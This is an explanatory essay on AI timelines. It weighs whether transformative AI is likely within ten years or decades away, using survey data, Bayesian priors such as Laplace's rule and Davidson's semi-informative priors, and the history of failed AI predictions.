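# Is transformative AI near, or is AI much harder than commonly assumed?

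## The two premises and how evidence could favour one

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people do by thinking, such as translating a text or proving a theorem. People have long speculated about how long AI will take to change the world as deeply as steam power and factories did. Progress has been fast since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and the question is now a practical one. Governments drafting AI laws and investors funding data centres act on some answer to it, even if they have never stated it.

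The near-term premise is that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, will probably arrive within about ten years. As of October 2026, that means a better-than-even chance of arrival by about 2036. The difficulty premise is that transformative AI is much harder to build than most people assume, and so is probably decades away. If "decades" means at least two, this implies a better-than-even chance that it arrives after 2046. However, transformative AI could be much harder to build than most people assume without being decades away.

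### What would have to arrive

The phrase "transformative AI" comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) used it for AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in any of several ways. AI could develop a technology that drives such a transition, doing all the work of human scientists without their help. It could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or accounted for more than half of its wages. Or a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of such a transition.

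The bar is higher than it sounds. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, complained that most people who met the definition took it to mean something much smaller. To show the size he had in mind he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The industrial revolution moved them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. He also separated the moment when such a change becomes more or less inevitable from the moment when people feel most of it: by 1810 industrialisation may already have been past stopping, with the bulk of its effects still to come. A forecast of "arrival" can refer to either moment. Both premises concern a society that is changing, so a capable machine that has changed little does not yet count. (Karnofsky's jobs test is looser here, since a system could pass it before anyone lost a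 job.)

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. "Transformative" describes AI's effect on the world, and AI can be general without being transformative, or transformative without being general. Karnofsky's example of transformation without AGI is a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up science enormously, but lacks many ordinary human abilities. AGI might also exist for some time before much changes. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) treat AGI's effect on society as a separate question. They argue that people who disagree about it differ mostly in their beliefs about how technology develops over history, so technical knowledge settles less of the disagreement than one would expect.

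AGI also has no sharp boundary. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, compares it to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see the cloud clearly from the valley, and from above it they know they have passed through it, but no single step took them inside. Ord thinks it is already getting misty. Some researchers go further. In an online Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, reported in the Romanian news article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (Playtech, 2026), 22.3% answered that AGI already exists. The poll is too small to be strong evidence, but those 23 people evidently do not use "AGI" to mean transformative AI, since no second industrial revolution has taken place.

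Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about a third concept, high-level machine intelligence, whose definition has changed over time. In the 2014 survey that Karnofsky used, it meant a system that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses the term "human-level" and sets the threshold at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, done better than the median person paid to do them. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents, "Think feasibility, not adoption." The definition in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* covers only cognitive tasks, so a machine could meet it without being able to do physical work such as bricklaying.

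Forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In their 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, Grace and colleagues found an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but not until 2116 for the automation of every occupation, which looks like nearly the same event. They could not explain the gap. They also found that people asked to name a year for a given probability put the even chance 17 years away, while people asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. The next round of the survey, with answers from December 2024, has a similar gap, with 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The 2042 date falls between the two premises, while 2098 is well within the range expected if AI is much harder than assumed.

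### The space between the premises

The two premises cannot both be true of the same event, but both can be false. Transformative AI might prove much harder than most people assume and still arrive in twelve years, for instance because funding and talent grow faster than the obstacles. Capable AI might also be easy to build but slow to change the world, because firms and public bodies take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. In that case, anyone who predicted a late date because AI is hard to build would have been right for the wrong reason.

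Some people think AGI is a hard problem but still give it an early date. According to Playtech, 66% of respondents in the Cybernews poll thought that AGI already existed or was at most five years off, and 52.4% thought that reaching it takes a fundamental breakthrough. Out of 103 people, those figures come to 68 and 54, so at least 19 must have given both answers.

Evidence against one premise therefore doesn't automatically support the other. If a heavily promoted AI system disappoints, the chance of transformative AI arriving by 2036 may fall, but that probability can shift to 2040 as easily as to 2070.

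### Harder than who assumes?

Whether AI is "harder than commonly assumed" depends on what people commonly assume, and that has changed. Helen Toner (2025) pointed out in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, that what now counts as a long timeline would once have been a short one. By her account, before ChatGPT, people with short timelines argued that very advanced AI might come within ten or twenty years and that preparation should start early. Their opponents replied that nothing suggested it would come in the next thirty. She recalls a 2016 post that used 8,500 words to defend a more than 10% chance of such AI by 2036. Karnofsky gave a similar figure that year. Under the near-term premise, the chance by 2036 is now above one half.

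By 2025, "short" and "long" timelines referred to much earlier dates than they once had. Ord's example of very short timelines is Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who thought systems equal to a country of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ord's example of long timelines is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, also describes the researchers' 2047 date as long by today's standards.

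The meaning of the difficulty premise depends on whose assumption it contradicts. Thinking AI is harder than Amodei assumes implies little more than a date after 2030, which is compatible with the near-term premise. The corresponding 2016 survey of researchers had a median of 2061, so thinking AI was harder than they did meant expecting it after that year. Opinion also differs between groups today. A commenter on Toner's post objected that long timelines had become short only among people in technology circles. Two months earlier, the commenter wrote, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". According to Portfolio, the survey samples probably underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its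 names.

The dates prevent this drift in the premise's meaning. "Probably after 2046" means the same thing whatever other people believe, and it is the part of the premise that evidence can support or weaken.

### What "hard" can mean

AI may be hard to invent, meaning that nobody yet knows the method and more computing power will not produce it. The 54 respondents in the Cybernews poll who said a fundamental breakthrough was needed had something like this in mind.

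AI may also be hard to make reliable. A system that can do each step of a long job may still fail at the whole job, because errors accumulate. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete a 100-step job correctly only about 37% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and nothing catches them. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that sceptics point to the silly errors language models still make. Such errors matter more in a long job than in an exam, where each one loses only a single mark.

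Putting a working system to use is also difficult. Ord told Robert Wiblin in an interview that even a superintelligence, a system far beyond the best human minds, might start out like an exceptionally bright graduate. Depending on the job, it could need six months to twenty years to become as competent as a senior professional.

These difficulties call for different evidence. A machine that proves a new theorem is evidence about whether the methods exist, weaker evidence about reliability, and almost no evidence about how quickly hospitals will reorganise their work. The surveys deliberately cover only feasibility, not adoption, so a respondent can answer 2042 and still believe that the world will change decades after that. On Karnofsky's definition, a system could be transformative in a few fields without human-like generality, so showing that a machine is unlikely to match people at everything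 does not show that transformative AI is far off.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has a convenient form for comparing two claims. It works with odds, the probability of one claim divided by the probability of the other:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first claim is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

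A buyer is looking at a used car. One in five cars of that model and age has a worn gearbox, so the prior odds of worn to sound are 1 to 4. On the test drive, the buyer hears a whine in second gear. If 60% of cars with a worn gearbox whine like this, and 10% of cars with a sound one do, the likelihood ratio is 60/10, or 6, and the posterior odds are 6 to 4. The probability of a worn gearbox rises from 20% to 60%.

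The car is also red. If 15% of cars with worn gearboxes are red, and 15% of cars with sound ones are too, the ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 6 to 4, however rare or striking red cars are. The usual mistake is to ask only whether the evidence fits a claim. A dramatic event can fit a favoured claim perfectly and still not help us choose between that claim and a rival that gave just as much reason to expect the event.

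The buyer multiplies the odds again for each new piece of evidence, but each ratio has to reflect what the buyer already knows. If a friend in the back seat hears the same whine, the buyer should not multiply by 6 a second time. Evidence often overlaps like this in the debate about AI, where many observers react to the same few results.

Weighing the evidence is harder with AI than with cars for two reasons. First, nobody has a stock of past cases from which to count the 60% and the 10%, so both figures are judgements, and careful people will differ over them. Second, the two premises don't cover every possibility, as a worn and a sound gearbox do, because transformative AI may also arrive in fifteen years. Evidence that best fits the middle dates can double the odds of the near-term premise against the difficulty premise while lowering the probability of both.

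### Broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues against joining either camp. Very well-informed people disagree, and anyone who holds a narrow range of dates must think it unlikely that an equally able person sees the matter more clearly, though between equals that should happen about half the time. Many of these forecasters also have wide ranges themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading proponent of short timelines who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks 2028 is the single most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Most people who hear a forecast of "four years" would assume a much narrower range of three to five years.

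Ord spreads his own probability more widely still. He forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its aims went wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. This is a definite position, and it conflicts with both premises, because a median between 2036 and 2046 gives the near-term premise and the difficulty premise each less than an even chance. The uncertainty also has consequences for action. Ord compares an official who hears about it and settles on a convenient date to a mayor who learns that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not.

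Ord's argument is strong against narrow ranges but does much less to show where the middle of a broad range should lie. By Ord's reading of Kokotajlo's distribution, the chance of transformative AI is 28% in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after, a total of 76% before the end of January 2037. Kokotajlo can therefore accept the near-term premise while being very uncertain. Ord is also very uncertain but does not accept it. The appeal to disagreement among equals also depends on who counts as an equal, and it would give a later answer if the physicists who laughed were included.

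Evidence changes a broad distribution over arrival years in the same way as it changes the probabilities of a pair of claims, with each year treated as a separate claim. One multiplies each year's probability by how likely the evidence would be if transformative AI arrived that year, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The passing of time is also evidence. If the current presidential term ends without transformative AI, Kokotajlo's 28% for that term drops to zero, and his 35% for the next term rises to 35/72, or about 49%, before accounting for any other evidence from those years.

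## How likely near-term transformative AI is before looking at current systems

Bayes' rule requires a starting probability, and people who argue about AI rarely state theirs. Someone who starts at 1% and someone who starts at 12% can agree on how much weight to give every later piece of evidence and still reach very different final probabilities. The hard part is choosing a starting probability without using evidence that should be counted later.

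In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when most people say AI research began. Once a year this person learns how many researchers are at work, how much computing power they use and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing about what the systems can do. The prior is the probability this person could reasonably assign to AGI.

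Davidson's question is about AGI rather than transformative AI, so his figures are only an approximate guide to the prior for the near-term premise.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French polymath Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that before the first day every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. On these assumptions, the chance of another sunrise is (N + 1)/(N + 2). You get the same answer by adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the fraction of days with a sunrise.

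For AGI, a trial is a year of research, and so far every trial has failed. After n failures the rule gives the next year a chance of 1/(n + 2). By 2026 the field had gone 70 years without AGI, so the chance for the next year is 1/72. To cover ten years, one multiplies the chances of failing in each of them, and nearly everything cancels:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

The chance of success within ten years is therefore 1 − 71/81, or about 12%.

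The rule starts from a very odd assumption, although it looks neutral. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year, a 91% chance within ten years, and about a 99% chance by 2026. Nobody who knew how long ambitious research projects take would have accepted those figures, and the 12% comes from updating them on 70 years without AGI. Davidson shows the flaw with a building that has stood for a month. Laplace's reasoning suggests that it will last about another month, because the rule ignores what people know about how long buildings usually stand.

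His second complaint is that the answer can depend on the length of a trial. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 91% with one-year trials, 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. Trial length matters much less today. Counted in months, the record is 840 failures, and the chance of success in the next 120 months is 1 − 841/961, or 12.5%. A long enough run of failures outweighs the choice of trial length. It also outweighs an initial assumption that the first-year chance is one half, but it has much less effect on the estimate of someone who expected AGI to take centuries.

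### A lower chance for the first year

Davidson keeps Laplace's machinery and replaces the first-year chance of 1/2 with a lower one, which he bases on the history of comparable projects. He calls the result a semi-informative prior. If the first-year chance is 1/N, then after n years of failure the chance of success at some point in the next m years is:

m / (N + n + m − 1)

With N = 2, n = 70 and m = 10, this gives Laplace's 10/81. Davidson's central choice of N = 300 gives 10/379, or about 2.6%. A first-year chance of 1/N implies an even chance of success within the first N − 1 years, which is easier to judge. Choosing 1/300 amounts to thinking, in 1956, that AGI had an even chance of arriving by about 2255.

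Like Laplace's, the formula assumes one imaginary success before research began. With fewer imaginary successes, each real failure lowers the estimate more. The choice makes little difference here, since halving that number lowers Davidson's figure for 2020 to 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

On these numbers, AI researchers' 70 years of failure to build AGI are only weak evidence that success is far off, though people often cite them as a reason to think so. The 70 failures lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/370, a cut of less than a fifth. Failure lowers the estimate much more for someone who expected quick success. Under Laplace's rule, for example, the yearly chance falls from 1/2 to 1/72. To get the chance for the next ten years below 1%, a sceptic needs a first-year chance below about 1/920. This implies that, even before anyone had tried, AGI should have looked more likely than not to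 take over nine centuries.

The result therefore depends almost entirely on the first-year chance. Davidson tries to estimate it using four reference classes, and the table below shows what each implies now. The last column comes from putting his values into the formula with 70 years of failure.

| What AGI is compared with | First-year chance | Chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
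| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field set out to build: optimistic reading | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| The same technologies: conservative reading | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| The same technologies: lower bound | 1/3000 | 0.3% |
| High-impact technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 5.6% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 4.8% |
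| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 4.0% |

Davidson thinks ambitious technologies are the most relevant class. He lists 11 successes from fields such as physics, medicine and transport, with a median completion time of 75 years. That median would put AGI at around 2031, but the list leaves out projects that failed or are still going, which his conservative reading tries to allow for. The class of transforming developments has very few members (he assumes two), and perhaps none is as large as AGI would be. The data on mathematical conjectures are the best of the four, because someone has counted how long conjectures stay open, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, calls all the arguments for it fairly weak, and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

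### Counting researchers and computing power instead of years

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. If the field grows at a steady rate, each year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year.

To connect this with the earlier figures, he sets 4.3% a year as the normal growth rate, at which the two ways of counting would agree. This was the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. For AI he uses about 11%, based on the growth in published papers. A year at 11% gives the same proportional growth as about two and a half years at 4.3%, so the 70 years of failure count as about 174, and the next ten years as about 25. The chance of AGI in those ten years is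 roughly 25/(300 + 174 + 25), or 5%, nearly double the 2.6% from counting years.

Steady growth in effort since 1956 increases the number of past failures as well as the number of attempts still to come. However fast that growth, the chance of transformative AI in the next ten years can't rise much above 10/80, or 12.5%. It can be higher only if effort has sped up recently, so that the coming decade holds an unusually large share of all the effort ever made.

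Computing power comes closer to fitting that description. Here Davidson counted each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone had used to develop a single AI system. The price of computing fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, and he expected it to fall another hundredfold by 2036. Spending on the largest training runs also grew more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. To compare extra computing power with extra research, he used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given score on an image-recognition benchmark by a factor of 44 in seven years. On that basis he treated one doubling of total research effort as worth about five doublings of computing power.

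The estimate depends a good deal on how much developers spend on training. Davidson puts the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 at 7% if the most expensive training run by 2036 costs $100 million, and at 13% if it costs $100 billion. He also tried estimates based on how much computation a human brain performs in 30 years and how much evolution needed to produce brains. These raised his central figure for computing power to 15%, though he admits that they depart from the spirit of the exercise.

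Knowing about spending also gives the isolated person evidence they should not have. As Davidson notes, a $100 billion training run is plausible only if earlier systems look promising and make money. Someone who raises the prior because of a spending boom and then counts the quality of the systems as separate evidence has partly counted the same evidence twice.

To combine all of this into his published estimate, Davidson gave 30% of the initial weight to each of the three ways of counting and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions under which AGI by 2020 had been most likely. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a low estimate of 1% and a high one of 18%. For 2100, his central estimate was only 20%. Almost six of the sixteen years covered by the 2036 estimates have now passed. Davidson calculated in advance that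 his central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. For anyone using his method now, that is a better starting point than the 8% that people usually quote.

AGI presumably requires several different abilities, and nobody could have built all of them in 1957, so assuming the same chance of success every year is not very realistic. Davidson tested a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements. He kept the chance of success in the first century at 25% and found that the chance for 2020 to 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. It rose because early success became almost impossible, so more of the same 25% fell in later decades.

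This result holds only for someone who does not know how many of the achievements are still missing. If three independent ones are missing, the chance of getting all three in those sixteen years is only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), even using Laplace's generous 20% for each. That would be a good reason to expect a late date, but it requires knowing what current systems lack and that no single method could supply all three.

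### Ten per cent for everything

*Thoughts on short timelines* (Tobias Baumann, 2018) argues against giving AGI within ten years a probability of around 10% just because nobody knows. The same reasoning would give 10% to advanced nanotechnology, a major nuclear catastrophe, and a complete breakdown of the global financial system, since nobody can be sure about those either. If ten independent events each have a 10% chance of happening within the decade, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With thirty events, it is 96%. Most decades see no such event, so the probability of the typical one must be much lower than 10%.

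This argument works well against a 10% probability that rests on ignorance alone. But it limits only the average probability over all such events, and some may deserve far more than the average. Davidson contrasts AGI with the philosopher's stone. People looked for the stone for centuries without success, no serious research field is looking for it now, and it may well be impossible. AGI has a research field with fast-growing resources, and humans already show that general intelligence can exist. Davidson also builds Baumann's worry into his method. He supposes that research fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020 and expects fewer than half of one, on average, to arrive in a decade. The table's ceiling of 1/100 comes from this expectation.

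Baumann's own estimate for AGI within ten years was "not more than 1-2%". Unlike Davidson's 2.6%, which is a prior, this estimate already includes judgements about AI progress and financial markets. Baumann argued that people are less ignorant than the 10% guess assumes, because they can look at the rate of progress in AI and at how technologies usually develop. In late 2018, he thought that breakthroughs were coming too rarely for AGI to be a decade away, and that investors confidently dismissed the idea. Someone who took his 1–2% as a prior and then lowered it because markets were calm would be counting the same evidence twice.

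### Default scepticism and the unusual century

Many people doubt that transformative AI is near for reasons that involve no calculation. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes what he calls the superintelligence perspective. On this view, AI will take over most of the work of building better AI within a few years, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and the world will change radically soon afterwards. That would be the largest and fastest transformation in human history. Williams's first reason for doubt is general: "Crazy things rarely happen. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence."

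The principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence follows from Bayes' rule, if an extraordinary claim is one with a low prior and extraordinary evidence is evidence with a high likelihood ratio. A claim with a 1% prior, for example, needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 99 to reach an even chance. The principle doesn't supply the prior, which has to come from some count of how often comparable things happen. Someone who set a low prior because such things are rare has already applied the principle and should not discount the claim again for sounding strange.

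The view that Williams doubts is also much stronger than the near-term premise, because it requires three things to happen in quick succession. Transformative AI by 2036 could come without superintelligence and has ten years to arrive rather than a few, so its prior probability should be higher. In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, a conversation with Yascha Mounk, Williams said he expected a technological revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution and in a much shorter time, but he doubts the speed and scale that others predict.

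In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky says his own first reaction was much like default scepticism, and he tries to work out what justifies it. When a founder announces that their startup will be the next Google, listeners think of all the startups that were not. That sets a low prior, so the founder has to show what makes this company different. In the case of AI, Karnofsky had claimed a 15–30% chance that this century is the most important in history, and counting centuries gives the equivalent prior. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, a randomly chosen century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

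He replies that this century is not a random pick. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and has already produced computers and begun exploring the solar system. He thinks it reasonable that people or their descendants will start a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each of those centuries about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being when it starts. He concedes that this is still about a hundred times too low to support his claim. But the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history combined, and it can't keep growing at the present rate for more than about another 80 centuries. The first programmable electronic computer is also less than a century old, so people living now are very close to the start of the effort to build AI.

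These facts make it a mistake to treat the present century as ordinary, but they are much weaker evidence about the present decade, since nearly all of them will be just as true in the 2060s. Karnofsky himself calls it a reasonable objection that the world economy has grown by only a few per cent a year for two centuries and shows no sign of speeding up, and he says this makes him especially sceptical of dates up to 2036. In 2021, he gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. These are his overall estimates, which take evidence about AI into account. His argument removes a good reason for ruling out transformative AI this century, but most of the case for the near-term premise still has to be made.

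### Who bears the burden of proof

Everyone who acts on the question has a prior, including people who have never thought about it, so both sides have a probability to justify, unlike in a court, where only one side has to prove its case. The burden on any claim is the gap between its prior and the probability that someone wants to give it. Anyone who holds the near-term premise needs enough evidence to move from a few per cent to more than 50%. Karnofsky needed much less, because his "more than 10%" by 2036 was close to Davidson's 8%, which is why he could say that the burden on him was not enormous.

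The prior favours the view that AGI is not near. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the chance that AGI arrives after 2046 or never is about 95%, and even under Laplace's rule it is 78%. Someone who thinks transformative AI is probably decades away can therefore rely on the prior until there is strong evidence to the contrary. But the prior doesn't support the claim that AI is harder than people assume, because the calculation contains no information about what makes AI hard. A sceptic who puts the chance by 2036 at one in a thousand also needs evidence, since even the lowest row of the table gives three times that.

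The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* compares estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction to a claim that aliens will probably land within ten years. Anybody would ask to see the evidence, and a government that acts on a forecast owes the public an explanation, which only the forecaster can provide. The same demand is fair for forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, and it applies just as much when a government does nothing because it has heard that AGI is only 1% likely.

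Outsiders also depend on AI developers for evidence. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recalls that in 1942 scientists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, worked through the physics, and found that it could not. The article argues that AI developers should bring similar rigor to their warnings of catastrophe, because most people cannot check what the most advanced systems can do. No known calculation can settle when AGI will arrive, but developers can at least publish the measurements on which their forecasts rest.

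Some people think years of rapid progress have shifted the burden of proof to the sceptics. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of thinking, at each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models since 2019, that it was implausible AI would become more intelligent. Alexander is a fierce opponent of Pinker's position, but if he is right about the record, the next prediction of that kind deserves less trust. Williams, whose views are much closer to Pinker's, also rejects confident predictions that progress is about to stop.

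The claim that AI progress will continue is much weaker than the claim that AI will transform society by 2036. Anyone who denies the first now needs a specific reason. The trends in what AI can do reduce the burden of proof for the second only as far as they are evidence for it, and that evidence should enter through the likelihood ratio. The isolated person of 1956 doesn't see those trends. Since Davidson wrote, more years without AGI have lowered that person's estimate, though it should also rise if research effort and computing power have grown faster than Davidson assumed.

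### How far the reference class moves the answer

Any event belongs to many classes, and events in some classes have happened more often than events in others. AGI is the goal of a research field, a possible transformation of work, an unsolved problem, and one of many dramatic things people have predicted. Probability theory doesn't determine which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. It is worse than usual for AGI because the classes that resemble it most have the fewest members.

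With everything else fixed, the probability of AGI in the next ten years ranges from 0.3% to 7.8% across the first-year chances in the table, a factor of 24. Within the narrower range that Davidson prefers, from 1/1000 to 1/100, it ranges from 0.9% to 5.6%, a factor of six. The other choices matter less. For example, one could date the start of the search for AGI to around 5000 BC instead of 1956, because people have always wanted to be spared work. This lowers the chance for 2020 to 2036 from 4.2% to 3.1% when Davidson weights each year by its share of technological progress. Counting every year equally would lower it to about 0.2%, but very little technological progress happened in most of those years.

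Under all of these choices, the prior alone puts the near-term premise well below an even chance. The choice affects how strong the evidence must be to raise it to even. With a first-year chance of 1/50, the evidence would have to be about 12 times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. The ratio rises to about 37 with 1/300 and about 307 with 1/3000. Laplace's rule, though flawed, gives the lowest ratio, about 7.

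## Arguments that general intelligence is hard to build

A low prior does not explain why AI would be hard to build, so the claim that it is harder than people assume needs further argument. Critics cite the long record of failed predictions, mistakes in how people reason about intelligence, a mathematical proof about learning from data, and abilities that current systems seem to lack.

### Seventy years of failed predictions

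Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A year later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, thought researchers would largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

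In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) describes these predictions as part of a cycle. A striking result leads researchers to promise general AI, governments and companies fund the work, progress stalls, and funding falls. People in the field call the periods of low funding AI winters. The first came in the 1970s, after Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown how little simple neural networks could do and official reviews in Britain and the United States had been very negative. Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, which are programs built from rules written by human specialists. These programs failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists relied on common sense that they had never put into the rules. A second winter followed, and when Mitchell received her doctorate in 1990, she was told to keep "artificial intelligence"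 off her job applications.

Self-driving cars are the best-known recent example of AI falling short of predictions. In 2016 *Business Insider* predicted 10 million of them on the road by 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million within a year, but neither prediction came true.

The argument from this history has three premises: experts have often predicted general AI within a generation, every such prediction whose date has passed was wrong, and today's experts have no better grounds than their predecessors had. The conclusion is that today's predictions are probably wrong too.

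The history of failed forecasts is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. Simon's forecast would have failed whether AGI arrives in 2030 or in 2130, so its failure doesn't favor either date. The prior also already accounts for the years without AGI. The record does show that confident experts have been a poor guide, which is a good reason to discount their confidence and stay near the prior, but not to go below it.

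Defenders of the early forecasters reply that the forecasters lacked computing power. Neural networks with many layers have existed since the 1970s, as Mitchell notes, but they became powerful only around 2010, when researchers had huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. The enormous fall in the price of computing since 1956 supports this defense. In 1958 the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, see and write. Later neural networks can now do much of this, though they arrived several decades later than expected.

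Slow hardware explains only part of this record. Faster machines would probably not have rescued the expert systems, because their builders could not write down what they knew. Those researchers lacked a working method, and a problem can fairly be called hard if finding one takes half a century. Each new generation of researchers has also had an explanation of why the previous one failed. Only evidence about current systems can support the claim that researchers have the method this time.

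That evidence is much better than it was in 1960 or 1984. Machines now hold conversations, write software and prove theorems, so the third premise, that today's experts have no better grounds, is hard to defend in full. Some forecasts from the present boom have also held up better than Simon's. In 2008 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Experts still dispute whether any system has done so, but the forecast is not absurd. Other forecasters have expected slower progress than actually occurred.

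Self-driving cars have changed as well. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries passengers without a driver in parts of several American cities. In 2025 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum post *At least an equal level of data efficiency*, one participant compared the safety claims of such companies to Soviet propaganda in 1988, and another pointed to crash data that Waymo has published. The latter conceded that Waymo makes the problem easier by keeping its cars within set areas, but argued that the cars automate a significant amount of human labour even though no one has solved AGI. The technology was not decades away, though it arrived later and in a narrower form than its promoters had promised.

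A rough correction based on how late Simon's prediction is gives a similar answer. He allowed twenty years and 66 have passed, so he was off by a factor of at least 3.3. If someone today predicts AGI in 2030, the same factor stretches the wait from four years to about thirteen, until around 2039 at the earliest. That falls between the near-term and difficulty premises.

### Four fallacies

Mitchell argues that experts keep making overconfident forecasts of human-level AI because they rely on four mistaken assumptions about intelligence.

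Mitchell disputes the assumption that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any impressive program is a step towards the goal. She cites the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell thought that building a successful chess machine would mean reaching the core of human intellect. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess.

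The comparison suits Deep Blue better than it suits a language model. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas one language model can translate a letter, correct a program and explain a tax form. This breadth weakens the claim that current progress is on the wrong path altogether, though it doesn't prove that the remaining distance is short.

Another mistake is to assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving, which is now called Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that perception and movement evolved over a very long time, so people do these things without noticing how complicated they are, whereas deliberate reasoning evolved recently and is less refined. To show that the mistake persists,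 Mitchell quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who wrote in 2016 that AI could probably automate, then or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second of thought.

Moravec's paradox describes a real pattern, but the list of things that are hard for machines keeps getting shorter. In 2021, Mitchell included carrying on a conversation, about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. Physical skill is a stronger example, although AI could transform science without it.

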